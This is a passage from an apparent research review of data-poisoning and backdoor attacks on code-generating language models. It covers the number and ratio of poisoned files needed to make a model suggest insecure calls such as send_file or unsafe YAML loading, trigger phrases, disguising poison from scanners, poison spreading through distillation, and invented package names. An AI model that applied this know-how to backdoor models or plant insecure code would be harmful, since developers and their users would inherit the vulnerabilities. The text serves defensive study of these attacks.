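Schuster and colleagues poisoned models to change a single setting within a call, such as the encryption mode. Later researchers poisoned models to suggest a different call or library. Several attacked more than one API with the same method, so their results indirectly test whether popular APIs are harder to attack.

### Four weaknesses in web code

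Aghakhani and colleagues attacked CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. Most of their tests used a version with 350 million parameters. It had already trained on general text and on code in six programming languages. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned, and ran a separate attack for each of four weaknesses:

- Flask, a popular framework for building websites, has a function called render_template that fills in a web page and neutralises any code a visitor has typed into a form. The bait called the underlying template engine, Jinja2, directly, which skips that protection.
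- Flask's send_from_directory checks that the file a visitor asks for is really in the permitted folder. The bait was send_file, which makes no such check.
- YAML is a text format that many programs use for settings. The safe_load function in Python's yaml library reads only plain data. The bait used the library's full loader, which can run code hidden in the file.
- A program can pass a visitor's input to a database separately from the query, so that the database doesn't treat the input as a command. The bait added quotation marks around the placeholders for that input, which undoes the protection in databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL.

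For each weakness, the team took ten real files that contained the secure code, replaced that code with the bait and copied each result 16 times. After training, the model completed 40 new files, each cut off just before the secure code. The team sampled 50 completions per file at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is, and reported results for the temperature at which the attack succeeded most often. A completion counted as a success only if it contained the exact weakness the team had planted.

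The average Attack@10 was 41.88% across the four weaknesses and one, two and three passes through the data. With 50 completions per file, the average rose to 56.88%. A larger CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters was slightly more resistant, with an average Attack@10 of 35.42%. Before the attack, the smaller model never produced the Jinja2 or YAML bait. It produced send_file at least once in ten tries for 12.5% of the files, and the SQL bait for 2.5%. Much of the paper is about disguising poisoned files from automated scanners. The disguise barely reduced the attack's success in one version and cut it by about half in another.

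In the send_file test, longer training weakened the plain attack, whose Attack@10 fell from 72.5% after two passes through the data to 45% after ten. The team had expected the opposite, since image classifiers usually fit poisoned data more closely as training goes on.

The team also tried targeting one developer with the send_file attack by adding a line with that person's email address to the poisoned files. After three passes, the plain attack succeeded on 75% of files within 50 completions, compared with 80% when untargeted. They tested only files that contained the line, so the result doesn't show whether the attack also affected other developers.

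### How well the counting model fits

The four secure options differ greatly in popularity. Aghakhani and colleagues counted the files that used each one in the part of their collection from which they built the poison, about 40% of 614,901 files. They don't give counts for the 80,000 fine-tuning files, but the clean files among them came at random from another part of the same collection, so scaling down the counts gives a rough estimate. The estimated clean files and predicted bait shares in this table are calculated from the paper's counts and don't appear in the paper.

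| Secure option | Files in the searched part | Estimated clean files in fine-tuning | Predicted share of the bait | Times the bait occurred in the whole collection | How the attack did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| render_template | 1,345 | 437 | 27% | 7 | Worst of the four |
| safe_load | 862 | 280 | 36% | 87 | Among the two best |
| SQL query with parameters | 249 | 81 | 66% | No figure | In between |
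| send_from_directory | 88 | 29 | 85% | 504 | Among the two best |

As the counting model predicts, the attack did worst on the most popular call and was among the most successful on the least popular one. But the model also predicts that the SQL query should be much easier to attack than safe_load, and the reverse happened.

The counting model also predicts far too much success overall. If each completion had a 27% chance of containing the bait, at least one of ten completions would contain it for about 96% of files, and the rates for the other three weaknesses would be even higher. The actual average was 42%. In the image experiments in *Nightshade*, by contrast, the model predicted too little success.

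One likely reason is that CodeGen had already trained on a lot of Python before fine-tuning, so it had seen many more clean examples than the estimate includes. Another possible reason is that 16 copies of a file teach the model less than 16 different files would. If each set of copies counted as a single example, the predicted Attack@10 would be about 20% for render_template, 30% for safe_load, 69% for the SQL query and 95% for send_from_directory. Their average, 53%, is much closer to the real average, but the SQL query and safe_load are still in the wrong order.

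Other evidence suggests that copies matter more than this. When Rubel and colleagues replaced near-copies with more varied files in a similar attack, the bait became less common or stayed about as common. But the varied files contained odd combinations of functions, which may have hidden a benefit of variety.

The SQL estimate is probably the least reliable. The 249 files include every query with at least one parameter, whatever its format, so some may already have been insecure. SQL queries also vary much more than calls to safe_load, and a completion with a different insecure query would have counted as a failure.

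The send_file case shows how hard it is to decide what to count. The bait, send_file, occurred 504 times in the whole collection. The secure call appeared in 88 files in 40% of the collection, so perhaps 220 files in all. Rubel and colleagues found send_file in only 5% of completions from a CodeGen model they had fine-tuned on clean data, whereas a model that chose between the calls in proportion to these counts would use it about 70% of the time.

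Most of those 504 uses probably occurred in different situations. For example, a program can safely use send_file to return a report it has just created. The test files also came from programmers who had chosen the secure function, and 87.5% of the files with that function import something from Flask with "send" in its name. In most cases this is presumably send_from_directory itself, so the secure function is already named at the top of the file. A typical YAML program starts with "import yaml", which doesn't name safe_load. This may be part of the reason safe_load was easier to attack than its popularity suggests.

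### Familiar and unfamiliar baits

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the poor result for render_template to the rarity of the bait, not the popularity of the secure call. The Jinja2 bait occurred only seven times in 18,310 repositories, and they expect it was similarly rare in CodeGen's earlier training data.

Longer baits are also less likely to appear in suggestions. If poisoning raised the probability of each unfamiliar token in a bait to 60%, a bait with one such token would appear 60% of the time, but a bait with five would appear only about 8% of the time. The Jinja2 bait requires the model to switch to another library and write a chain of calls, but send_file and send_from_directory begin the same way, so the model only needs to end the name differently.

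The results can't distinguish this explanation from the counting model. Among the three weaknesses for which the paper counts the bait, the bait is rarer when the secure call has more clean examples, so both explanations put the three in the same order. The SQL query could help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report how often its bait occurred.

Rubel and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested attacks involving seven weaknesses on CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using public Python code from the CodeParrot dataset. For six of the weaknesses, the trigger included a licence comment that appears in 0.13% of files. If a call appears in 1% of files and the comment is unrelated to it, about one file in 77,000 contains both. In all six cases, there were therefore very few clean examples of the full trigger, however popular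 the library was.

Results varied across the six attacks, which suggests that clean examples were not the only factor. The table shows how often the bait appeared in completions when the comment was present, with the rate for files without the comment in parentheses. Poison made up 2% of the training data.

| Bait | 350 million parameters | 2 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| send_file | 64% (7%) | 77% (7%) | 73% (6%) |
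| ECB mode for AES | 57% (5%) | 69% (9%) | 13% (12%) |
| Unsafe YAML loading | 41% (5%) | 14% (3%) | 12% (1%) |
| Connection without certificate checks | 17% (5%) | 15% (4%) | 22% (11%) |
| Low iteration count for password hashing | 1% (1%) | 1% (1%) | 0% (1%) |
| Direct call to Jinja2 | 1% (1%) | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The three baits that Aghakhani and colleagues counted rank in the same order here, with send_file first, YAML loading second and Jinja2 last. Rubel and colleagues also explain the Jinja2 and certificate results similarly, describing both baits as "rare code for common programming tasks". The studies are not fully independent, because they used the same family of models and almost the same Jinja2 bait. But the certificate case is new, and the agreement makes it more likely that familiarity matters.

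However, Schuster and colleagues found that a model only partly treats files with a rare marker as a separate case. Clean examples of a call could therefore still have influenced its completions.

Rubel and colleagues blame the failure of their password-hashing attack on the disguise they used, which worked badly with numbers. In a simpler version of the attack, the smallest model suggested the low iteration count 68% of the time, so a result near zero doesn't show that an API is safe. The SQL attack failed even in its simpler version.

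In the simpler version, targeting also depended on the amount of poison. The trigger for send_file was the text of the Apache licence, which appeared in about 8% of files. When 0.2% of the training data was poisoned, the smallest model suggested send_file in 13% of completions with the licence and 12% without it. At 1%, it did so in 64% with the licence and 7% without it. With little poison, the attack also affected files without the licence, as data poisoning did with GPT-2.

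### Teaching a new habit or strengthening an old one

*LLM Hypnosis* compares familiar and unfamiliar behaviour in a different kind of training, where the developer trains the model on all users' ratings of its answers. The attacker can only write prompts and rate answers, so they cannot insert code directly. They prompt the model so that it sometimes gives the insecure answer, then rate that answer positively.

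The experiments used Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 feedback examples, 10% of them poisoned. The code test targeted an option in the `requests` library that switches off certificate checks. The trained model used this option in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding questions. When it had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

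The same amount of poison could not make the model describe an invented animal in its own words. The model chose the false description in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%, but still gave its original answers to open-ended questions. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers were. The paper concludes that shifting a model towards something it already does is easier than teaching it something new.

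This fits the evidence on baits. Switching off certificate checks is a well-known shortcut in Python scripts, so the model had probably seen it many times. But the paper's coding example asks for a script that contacts one particular financial website, and the attacker's prompts named the same site. The experiment may therefore have taught the model to switch off the checks for that site, more than to do so whenever it uses `requests`.

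### The number and consistency of insecure examples

Tran and colleagues attacked a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. They used model poisoning, so they could train on far more examples than an outsider could probably get into a dataset. They had a model write the code for the examples and checked it with CodeQL, a tool that searches programs for known weaknesses. Half of the training samples were poisoned and half were harmless. The trigger was a particular style of code formatting.

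The table shows how often the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code when completing real files related to each weakness.

| Weakness | Training samples | Files in the trigger style | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (unsafe web pages) | 32,706 | 95.2% | 9.5% |
| Command injection (visitors can run system commands) | 24,190 | 80.9% | 3.6% |
| Missing input checks | 19,846 | 90.9% | 5.8% |
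| Path traversal (visitors can read forbidden files) | 18,300 | 64.8% | 5.4% |
| SQL injection | 13,638 | 35.3% | 1.1% |

Cross-site scripting, the weakness that the Jinja2 bait creates, was the hardest to plant in both CodeGen studies but the easiest in Tran and colleagues' study. The difference probably comes from the bait, since Tran and colleagues counted any code that CodeQL flagged for cross-site scripting, while the CodeGen studies counted only one unusual way of calling Jinja2. The earlier failures therefore don't show that code for displaying web pages is hard to poison.

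Success also roughly follows the number of training samples, with only command injection and missing input checks out of order. Five weaknesses are too few to establish a trend, and Tran and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the weak SQL result, that Qwen's developers had trained it especially well to avoid this mistake. The SQL attack also reduced the model's general ability the most, lowering its score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, from 85.4% to 73.8%.

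An earlier experiment by the same team tested whether ordinary insecure code could serve as the poison. They scanned 6 million public files with CodeQL and fine-tuned a model for one pass on the vulnerable ones. The share of vulnerable completions rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for missing input checks, from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal, and only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. They couldn't test command injection because they found too few examples.

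Tran and colleagues blame the small number and low quality of the examples, and the variety of tasks in the files. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models give more weight to errors that follow a consistent rule than to random ones. An attacker can repeat the same mistake in the same kind of program in every poisoned file, while careless programmers make different mistakes in different places. Consistency might help an attacker most in a rare library, where there is little other code, but the experiment did not test this.

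### Replacing the library itself

An attacker can also try to change which library a model imports. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, a study of distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". In their scenario, an attacker bribes some of the contractors who write the teacher's instruction data but has no access to the student's training.

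In the code tests, the teacher was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 5,000 Python programming instructions and answers, some of them poisoned. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was then trained on the teacher's answers to other instructions. The bait replaced the import of a very popular library for reading web pages with an import under a made-up name that stood for an outdated or unverified version.

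Unpoisoned models never used the made-up name, but the poisoned teacher used it in 58% of its answers and the student in 77%. In another test, the planted code limited the range of random seeds in password generators, which made them predictable. This flaw appeared in 75.8% of the teacher's answers and 88.5% of the student's, up from zero for both. The main text doesn't give a separate poison count for the code tests. In the main experiments, which planted advertisements, 25 or 50 poisoned samples out of 10,000 were enough.

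The library's popularity did not protect it, even though Qwen and Gemma must both have seen its real name a huge number of times in pretraining. The attack came later, in a dataset of only 5,000 instructions. Probably few of these involved reading web pages, so the poison could have made up a large part of the relevant examples at that stage. This supports the prediction that popularity protects an API less when poisoning happens late in training.

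The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that rare baits are difficult to teach, since the unpoisoned models never used the made-up name. But the name resembles the real one and the rest of the program stays the same, so the model had to change only a short piece of text in a familiar line. The Jinja2 bait required an unfamiliar sequence of calls. An unfamiliar bait may be easy to teach if it is short and sits inside code that the model already writes.

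The student used the bait more often than the teacher did, even though it never trained on the attacker's examples. This matters because so much fine-tuning data is now synthetic. A developer who removed every poisoned file from their own dataset could still train a model that suggests the bait if a poisoned model generated their synthetic data.

To exploit a changed import, the attacker would also have to publish a package that provides the made-up module and get users to install it. An insecure call such as send_file needs neither step, because the programmer already has the library.

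### A comparison that is still missing

None of these experiments compared APIs that differed only in how common they were. The weaknesses they compared also differed in the length and familiarity of the bait, the hints in the rest of the file and how well the disguise worked. Rubel and colleagues suggest that a library's popularity and the structure of the insecure code both affect how hard the library is to attack, but they leave the relationship to future work.

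The simplest improvement would be to repeat the safe_load attack with the same 160 poisoned files but replace some of the estimated 280 clean files with unrelated code. The counting model predicts that reducing the clean files to 140 would raise the bait's share from 36% to 53%, and reducing them to 35 would raise it to 82%. The fixed-number view predicts little change.

This would not remove the clean examples from the model's earlier training, which may be why the counting model overestimated success for CodeGen. To control for those examples, researchers could train a small model from scratch. They could copy the code for one real library under several invented names, include a different number of files for each, and attack every copy with the same bait. The copies would be equally difficult to use and have equally familiar insecure options, so any consistent difference would come from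 their frequency.

Such a study would need more test files than Aghakhani and colleagues used. With 40 files per API, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the study could miss a moderate effect of rarity. With 400 files, the margin would be about 5 points.

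## Experiments on the number and share of poisoned examples

The counting model and the fixed-number view differ on whether clean examples of the same context weaken an attack. Most experiments on this question have varied the total amount of clean data, but a training set can double in size without gaining any examples of a particular library.

### A fixed number of documents in pretraining

Researchers used to describe poison mainly by its share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.001% of the pretraining data was enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. All of the models in that study trained on the same number of tokens, so the results couldn't show whether the share or the total amount of poison mattered. A share of 0.001% is 120,000 tokens in a dataset of 12 billion but 2.6 million in one of 260 billion.

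Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share by repeating the gibberish attack on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

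The experiments measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger phrase meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The roughly 20-fold difference in share therefore had little effect on the result.

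The team found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger phrase. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter language model unrelated to the completion tool of the same name that Schuster and colleagues attacked. They varied the poison from 0.1% to 5% of the data, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also gave the same poison to copies of the model taken from early, middle and late pretraining. All three learned the behaviour after about four batches of poisoned text, regardless of how much clean text they had already trained on.

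Even when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, getting them into the dataset can take a lot of work. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in.

### Fine-tuning and later clean training

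Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They fitted a formula to the results and estimated that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and 34 in the larger one. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

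The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, mattered more. Reducing it 16-fold raised the number of poisoned examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90.

The make-up of the Llama datasets limits how far this result applies to rare libraries. The datasets contained harmful requests with the trigger phrase and a harmful answer, an equal number of harmful requests without the phrase that were refused, and ordinary harmless requests. Only the number of harmless requests increased independently of the poison. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but it didn't test cases where closely related clean examples greatly outnumber the poisoned ones.

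Further training on clean data weakened the attacks. When the German-switching model continued pretraining on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

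Examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers, and 100 of these brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it almost to zero. The models and their training histories differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an opposing example has far more effect than an unrelated one.

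This could make rare libraries more exposed, regardless of how easily the model learns the bait at first. If a developer continues training on ordinary code, that code will include many secure AES calls but perhaps no calls to an obscure library, so the bait for the obscure library might last longer. None of these experiments tested this.

### How many poisoned examples are enough

Other studies show that 250 is not a general minimum. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used 20 to 400 poisoned examples to make models of up to 11 billion parameters label hostile texts that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive. With 100 examples, a 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled 92.8% of such texts. The experiments did not vary the amount of clean data.

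Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, poisoned models that write short pieces of Python from English descriptions. They used no trigger phrase, so any request of the right kind could produce insecure code. With 20 poisoned examples, 2.9% of the data, the two pretrained models wrote insecure code for 12% to 41% of the relevant test descriptions. Between 5 and 40 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points for every five added, reaching 81% in the best case. Each poisoned example replaced the secure version of the same code in a dataset of fixed size, so as the number of poisoned examples rose, their share also rose and the number of competing clean examples fell.

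In *SilentCall*, the closest replication of the fixed-number result, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a malicious command to its work whenever the stated date fell in 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean examples from 795 to 3,181. They counted a run as successful if the agent added the command in at least 90% of cases. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. In four runs that differed only in their random seed, the rate at which the agent added the command ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

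The ratio of poisoned to clean examples did affect how precisely the attack was targeted. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models added the command in at most 2% of cases with other dates, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This resembles the leakage that Schuster and colleagues found with targeted data poisoning.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder case for the attacker. Only the pretraining data was poisoned, and the models then went through full clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make them command-line agents. The attack succeeded if an agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. In single runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with an artificial trigger, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500 reduced success from 20.0% to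 1.4%. Even 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, although these were much shorter and the total number of poisoned tokens was similar. The documents' wording also had a large effect. With a more natural trigger and the same share of poison, one style of document gave 92.7% success and another gave 3.2%.

The table puts the results side by side.

| Study | Stage poisoned | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples |
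|---|---|---|---|
| Cotroneo and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Insecure Python code | 20 gave 12–41% success in pretrained models |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50–90 for over 80% success |
| Wan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Misjudging texts that contain a phrase | 100 gave 92.8% success |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering in German after training on lists of numbers | About 500 |
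| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Extra malicious command | At least 750, usually about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean training | Malicious command | 2,500 gave 1.4% success |

The studies define success differently, so the order is only rough. Still, the minimum seems to be lower when the behaviour is close to what the model already does, and higher when the attack has to survive more training. It is probably near the low end for an insecure option that many programmers already use.

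This changes the estimate of how rare a library can be before further rarity stops helping the attacker. With a minimum of 250 poisoned examples and the 2% ratio from *Nightshade*, the estimate was 12,500 clean examples. At the same ratio, a minimum of 20 would lower it to 1,000, and a minimum of 750 would raise it to 37,500.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison depends on model size and on how far training has progressed. This doesn't contradict the fixed-number result, because the paper measures the general damage that gibberish or language-switching text does to a model's predictions on clean data, not the success of an attack with a trigger.

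### Triggers with and without clean competitors

Souly and colleagues used artificial phrases, including one made of three Latin-sounding words, that have almost no clean examples to counteract the poisoned ones, however large the dataset. But if a developer doubles a code dataset by sampling more repositories of the same kind, the number of clean AES calls also roughly doubles. The fixed-number result is therefore not evidence that the same number of poisoned examples would work for a common idiom.

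Pallakonda and colleagues used an ordinary trigger, a date in 2026, but their training data also contained no examples of the agent behaving properly when the trigger was present. Every clean conversation had an earlier date.

Some results suggest that competition from clean examples does matter. Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs don't visibly show it. The trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the training data came from a model without it. That experiment probably had no trigger to mark the poisoned examples, so the clean ones would have competed with them directly.

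Other results point the other way. Wan and colleagues made "this talentless actor" work as a sign of a positive text, although the phrase is negative and the model must have learned its meaning in pretraining. But they did so in fine-tuning, on only about 5,000 examples, where few clean texts would have contained the phrase. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues had far more success with file paths that contained a company's name (92.7%) than with a string that never occurs in ordinary text (10.5%). Clean texts could also contain such paths, but probably few web texts do. The tests also differed in where they placed the triggers, with the paths in the user's request and the artificial string inside other text.

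### Larger training sets for code

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, because their triggers were ordinary code. They kept the same 160 poisoned files and increased the fine-tuning set from 80,000 to 160,000 files, which halved the poison share to 0.1%. The average Attack@10 across the four weaknesses fell from 41.88% to 36.25%. For send_file, they also tried 240,000 files, and the best Attack@10 over three passes through the data fell only from 80% to 77.5%, a difference of one of the 40 test files.

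They concluded that the smaller share made no significant difference, and suggested that large models memorise rare training examples, so the poison works as long as it is present. But the extra files came at random from the same collection, so the number of competing secure calls should have grown in proportion, and the counting model therefore predicts a fall as well. The table compares its predictions, calculated from the paper's file counts, with the measured results.

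| | Average, 80,000 files | Average, 160,000 files | send_file, 80,000 files | send_file, 240,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured Attack@10 | 42% | 36% | 80% | 78% |
| Counting model, every copy counts | 99% | 93% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Counting model, 16 copies count as one | 53% | 38% | 95% | 67% |

Counting every copy makes the model's predictions far too high, though both predicted changes are about the right size. Counting the copies as one example brings the predictions closer to the average, but the model then predicts a large fall for send_file that did not happen. The fixed-number view predicts no change, which also fits. The average comes from 160 test files and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so its fall of 5.6 points could be due to chance.

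Attack@10 is also a poor measure for this purpose because it hardly changes while the bait is fairly common. If the number of clean safe_load files increased from 140 to 560, the counting model predicts that the bait's share of single completions would fall from 53% to 22%, while Attack@10 would fall only from over 99% to 92%.

### The experiment that would decide

The experiment suggested earlier for safe_load, which holds the poison fixed and varies the number of clean files, would be decisive if researchers repeated it with several poison counts, as Pallakonda and colleagues did for their agent. Researchers should also measure how often a single completion contains the bait.

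An experiment could test 40, 160 and 640 poisoned files, each against 140, 560 and 2,240 clean ones. If only the ratio matters, 40 against 140, 160 against 560 and 640 against 2,240 should work about equally well. If only the number of poisoned files matters, 160 should work equally well against any of the three clean counts. If the ratio matters but the attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned files, 40 might fail even against 140 clean ones. Choosing a still rarer library would then not help the attacker without more poisoned files.

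## How unpoisoned models handle rare APIs and invent package names

If rarity makes an API easier to poison, unpoisoned models should already be weaker on rare APIs than on common ones. Researchers have measured two such weaknesses. Models get calls to rarely used APIs wrong, and they refer to packages that don't exist.

### Calls to rare cloud APIs

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurement in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*. They built CloudAPIBench, which has 622 Python tasks that each require one particular call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. Each prompt contains the import lines, some variables and a comment describing what the call should do, and stops just before the call.

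The team estimated how common each API was by counting definitions of and calls to functions with the same name in relevant files of The Stack v2. They classed APIs with at most 10 occurrences as low-frequency, those with 11 to 100 as medium-frequency, and those with more than 100 as high-frequency. The reported percentages imply 267 low-frequency, 150 medium-frequency and 205 high-frequency tasks. They checked each answer by testing whether the model's call fitted a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one.

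All twelve models did best on common APIs and worst on rare ones. The table shows the share of valid calls for six of the models.

| Model | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| Granite-Code-20B | 88% | 69% | 32% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| CodeGemma-2B | 80% | 27% | 4% |

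These models date from 2024, and newer ones presumably get more of the rare calls right, so the gap between the columns is more informative than the exact percentages. The gap was smaller for larger models in the same family, but it didn't disappear.

The StarCoder2 models were trained on The Stack v2, so for them the frequencies describe the actual training data. StarCoder2-15B still produced a valid call for a quarter of the APIs that occurred at most ten times. It probably guessed many of these calls, because cloud libraries tend to name their functions in a regular way and the comment in the prompt describes what the function does. This fits the idea that a model partly makes up for missing examples with what it learned from similar APIs.

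Low-frequency APIs may also be newer or more complicated. Jain and colleagues chose APIs of varied complexity in each frequency class to reduce this problem, but they couldn't vary the frequency of a single API while holding everything else constant. They also measured whether calls were valid, not whether they were secure. An invalid call usually causes an error and is rarely dangerous, so these results don't show how often an unpoisoned model suggests an insecure call to a rare API.

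Results from Jain and colleagues support a suggestion from the case studies by Schuster and colleagues, where a model was much less confident about an unfamiliar call than about an ordinary AES call. Jain and colleagues measured confidence as the lowest probability a model gave to any token in the function's name, and flagged a call if the function didn't exist or the confidence was below 0.8. This flagged 3% of GPT-4o's calls on high-frequency tasks and 51% on low-frequency ones. For StarCoder2-15B, the figures were 21% and 70%. An attacker should find it easier to change a low-confidence prediction, although this study didn't involve poisoning.

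### What documentation changed

Jain and colleagues also tested whether documentation in the prompt could make up for missing training examples. StarCoder2-3B made valid calls in 42% of all tasks without help. Adding the correct function's name raised this to 53%, and adding a list of its arguments as well raised it to 87%. The list took up only about 50 tokens.

In practice, an assistant first has to find the right documentation page. The team simulated a search tool that returned documentation for one function and chose the correct function half of the time. They compared giving the model this documentation for every task with giving it only when the confidence test flagged the model's first attempt.

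| Model and use of documentation | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, always | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, only when flagged | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| StarCoder2-15B, none | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| StarCoder2-15B, always | 70% | 59% | 49% |
| StarCoder2-15B, only when flagged | 89% | 59% | 46% |

With documentation in every prompt, GPT-4o's results were close to 50% for all three classes, about the same as the share of correct pages. It seems to have followed whatever page it received, even when it would have called the API correctly without one. The instruction to use the documentation as a reference probably encouraged this. Abundant training examples therefore did little to protect common APIs against misleading documentation, which matters for attacks that plant false documentation.

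### Invented package names in 2024

The other weakness is package hallucination. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of it, *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security 2025. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those also in JavaScript, giving each model about 19,200 prompts per language and collecting 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were coding tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of widely downloaded packages.

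Import lines don't reliably show which package a program needs, so the team collected package names in three other ways. They searched the answers for install commands, asked each model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original task. They then looked up every name in January 2024 lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those packages didn't exist. The invented names included 205,474 distinct ones. On average, the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. In Python, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.12%.

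Most of the names came from direct questions about packages, so the headline rates describe a model's answers when a user asks what to install. An install command that a model writes unprompted is more dangerous, because a user may copy it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 1,381 such commands for Python, and 3.77% of them named an invented package, close to its overall rate.

Some studies may overstate how often models invent packages because they count modules that come with the programming language as invented when they don't find them in the package registry. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake raised the measured rate of invented Python packages for eight small open models from 24.7% to 32.3%. It is unclear whether the same mistake affected the figures from Spracklen and colleagues.

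### Why repetition matters

An attacker who registers an invented package name needs a model to suggest that name again to someone else. To test how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts, in more than one run for 58%, and in none for 39%.

These names are therefore often not accidents of random sampling, and can be the model's most likely answer. When the team restricted the models to their most likely tokens, the share of invented names rose slightly.

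The 43% may still overstate how predictable the names are in real use. The team generated code at a temperature of 0.7 but asked the questions about packages at 0.01, where a model gives almost the same answer every time. If the repeated runs used the same settings, some of the repetition came from the low temperature. The repeated prompts were also identical, whereas an attacker's victims would word their requests differently.

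Of the invented names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family. An attacker who studied one model would therefore have learned little about the names the others invented.

### The rates in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In the November 2026 version of the paper, he checked each package name against the live registries. He counted a name as absent only if two different kinds of query failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. He still counted a name as invented if somebody registered the package after the model named it.

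| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst by mentions and best by answers, mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Developers have since released stronger models, and Churilov did not test assistants that can search the web or look up a package before suggesting it.

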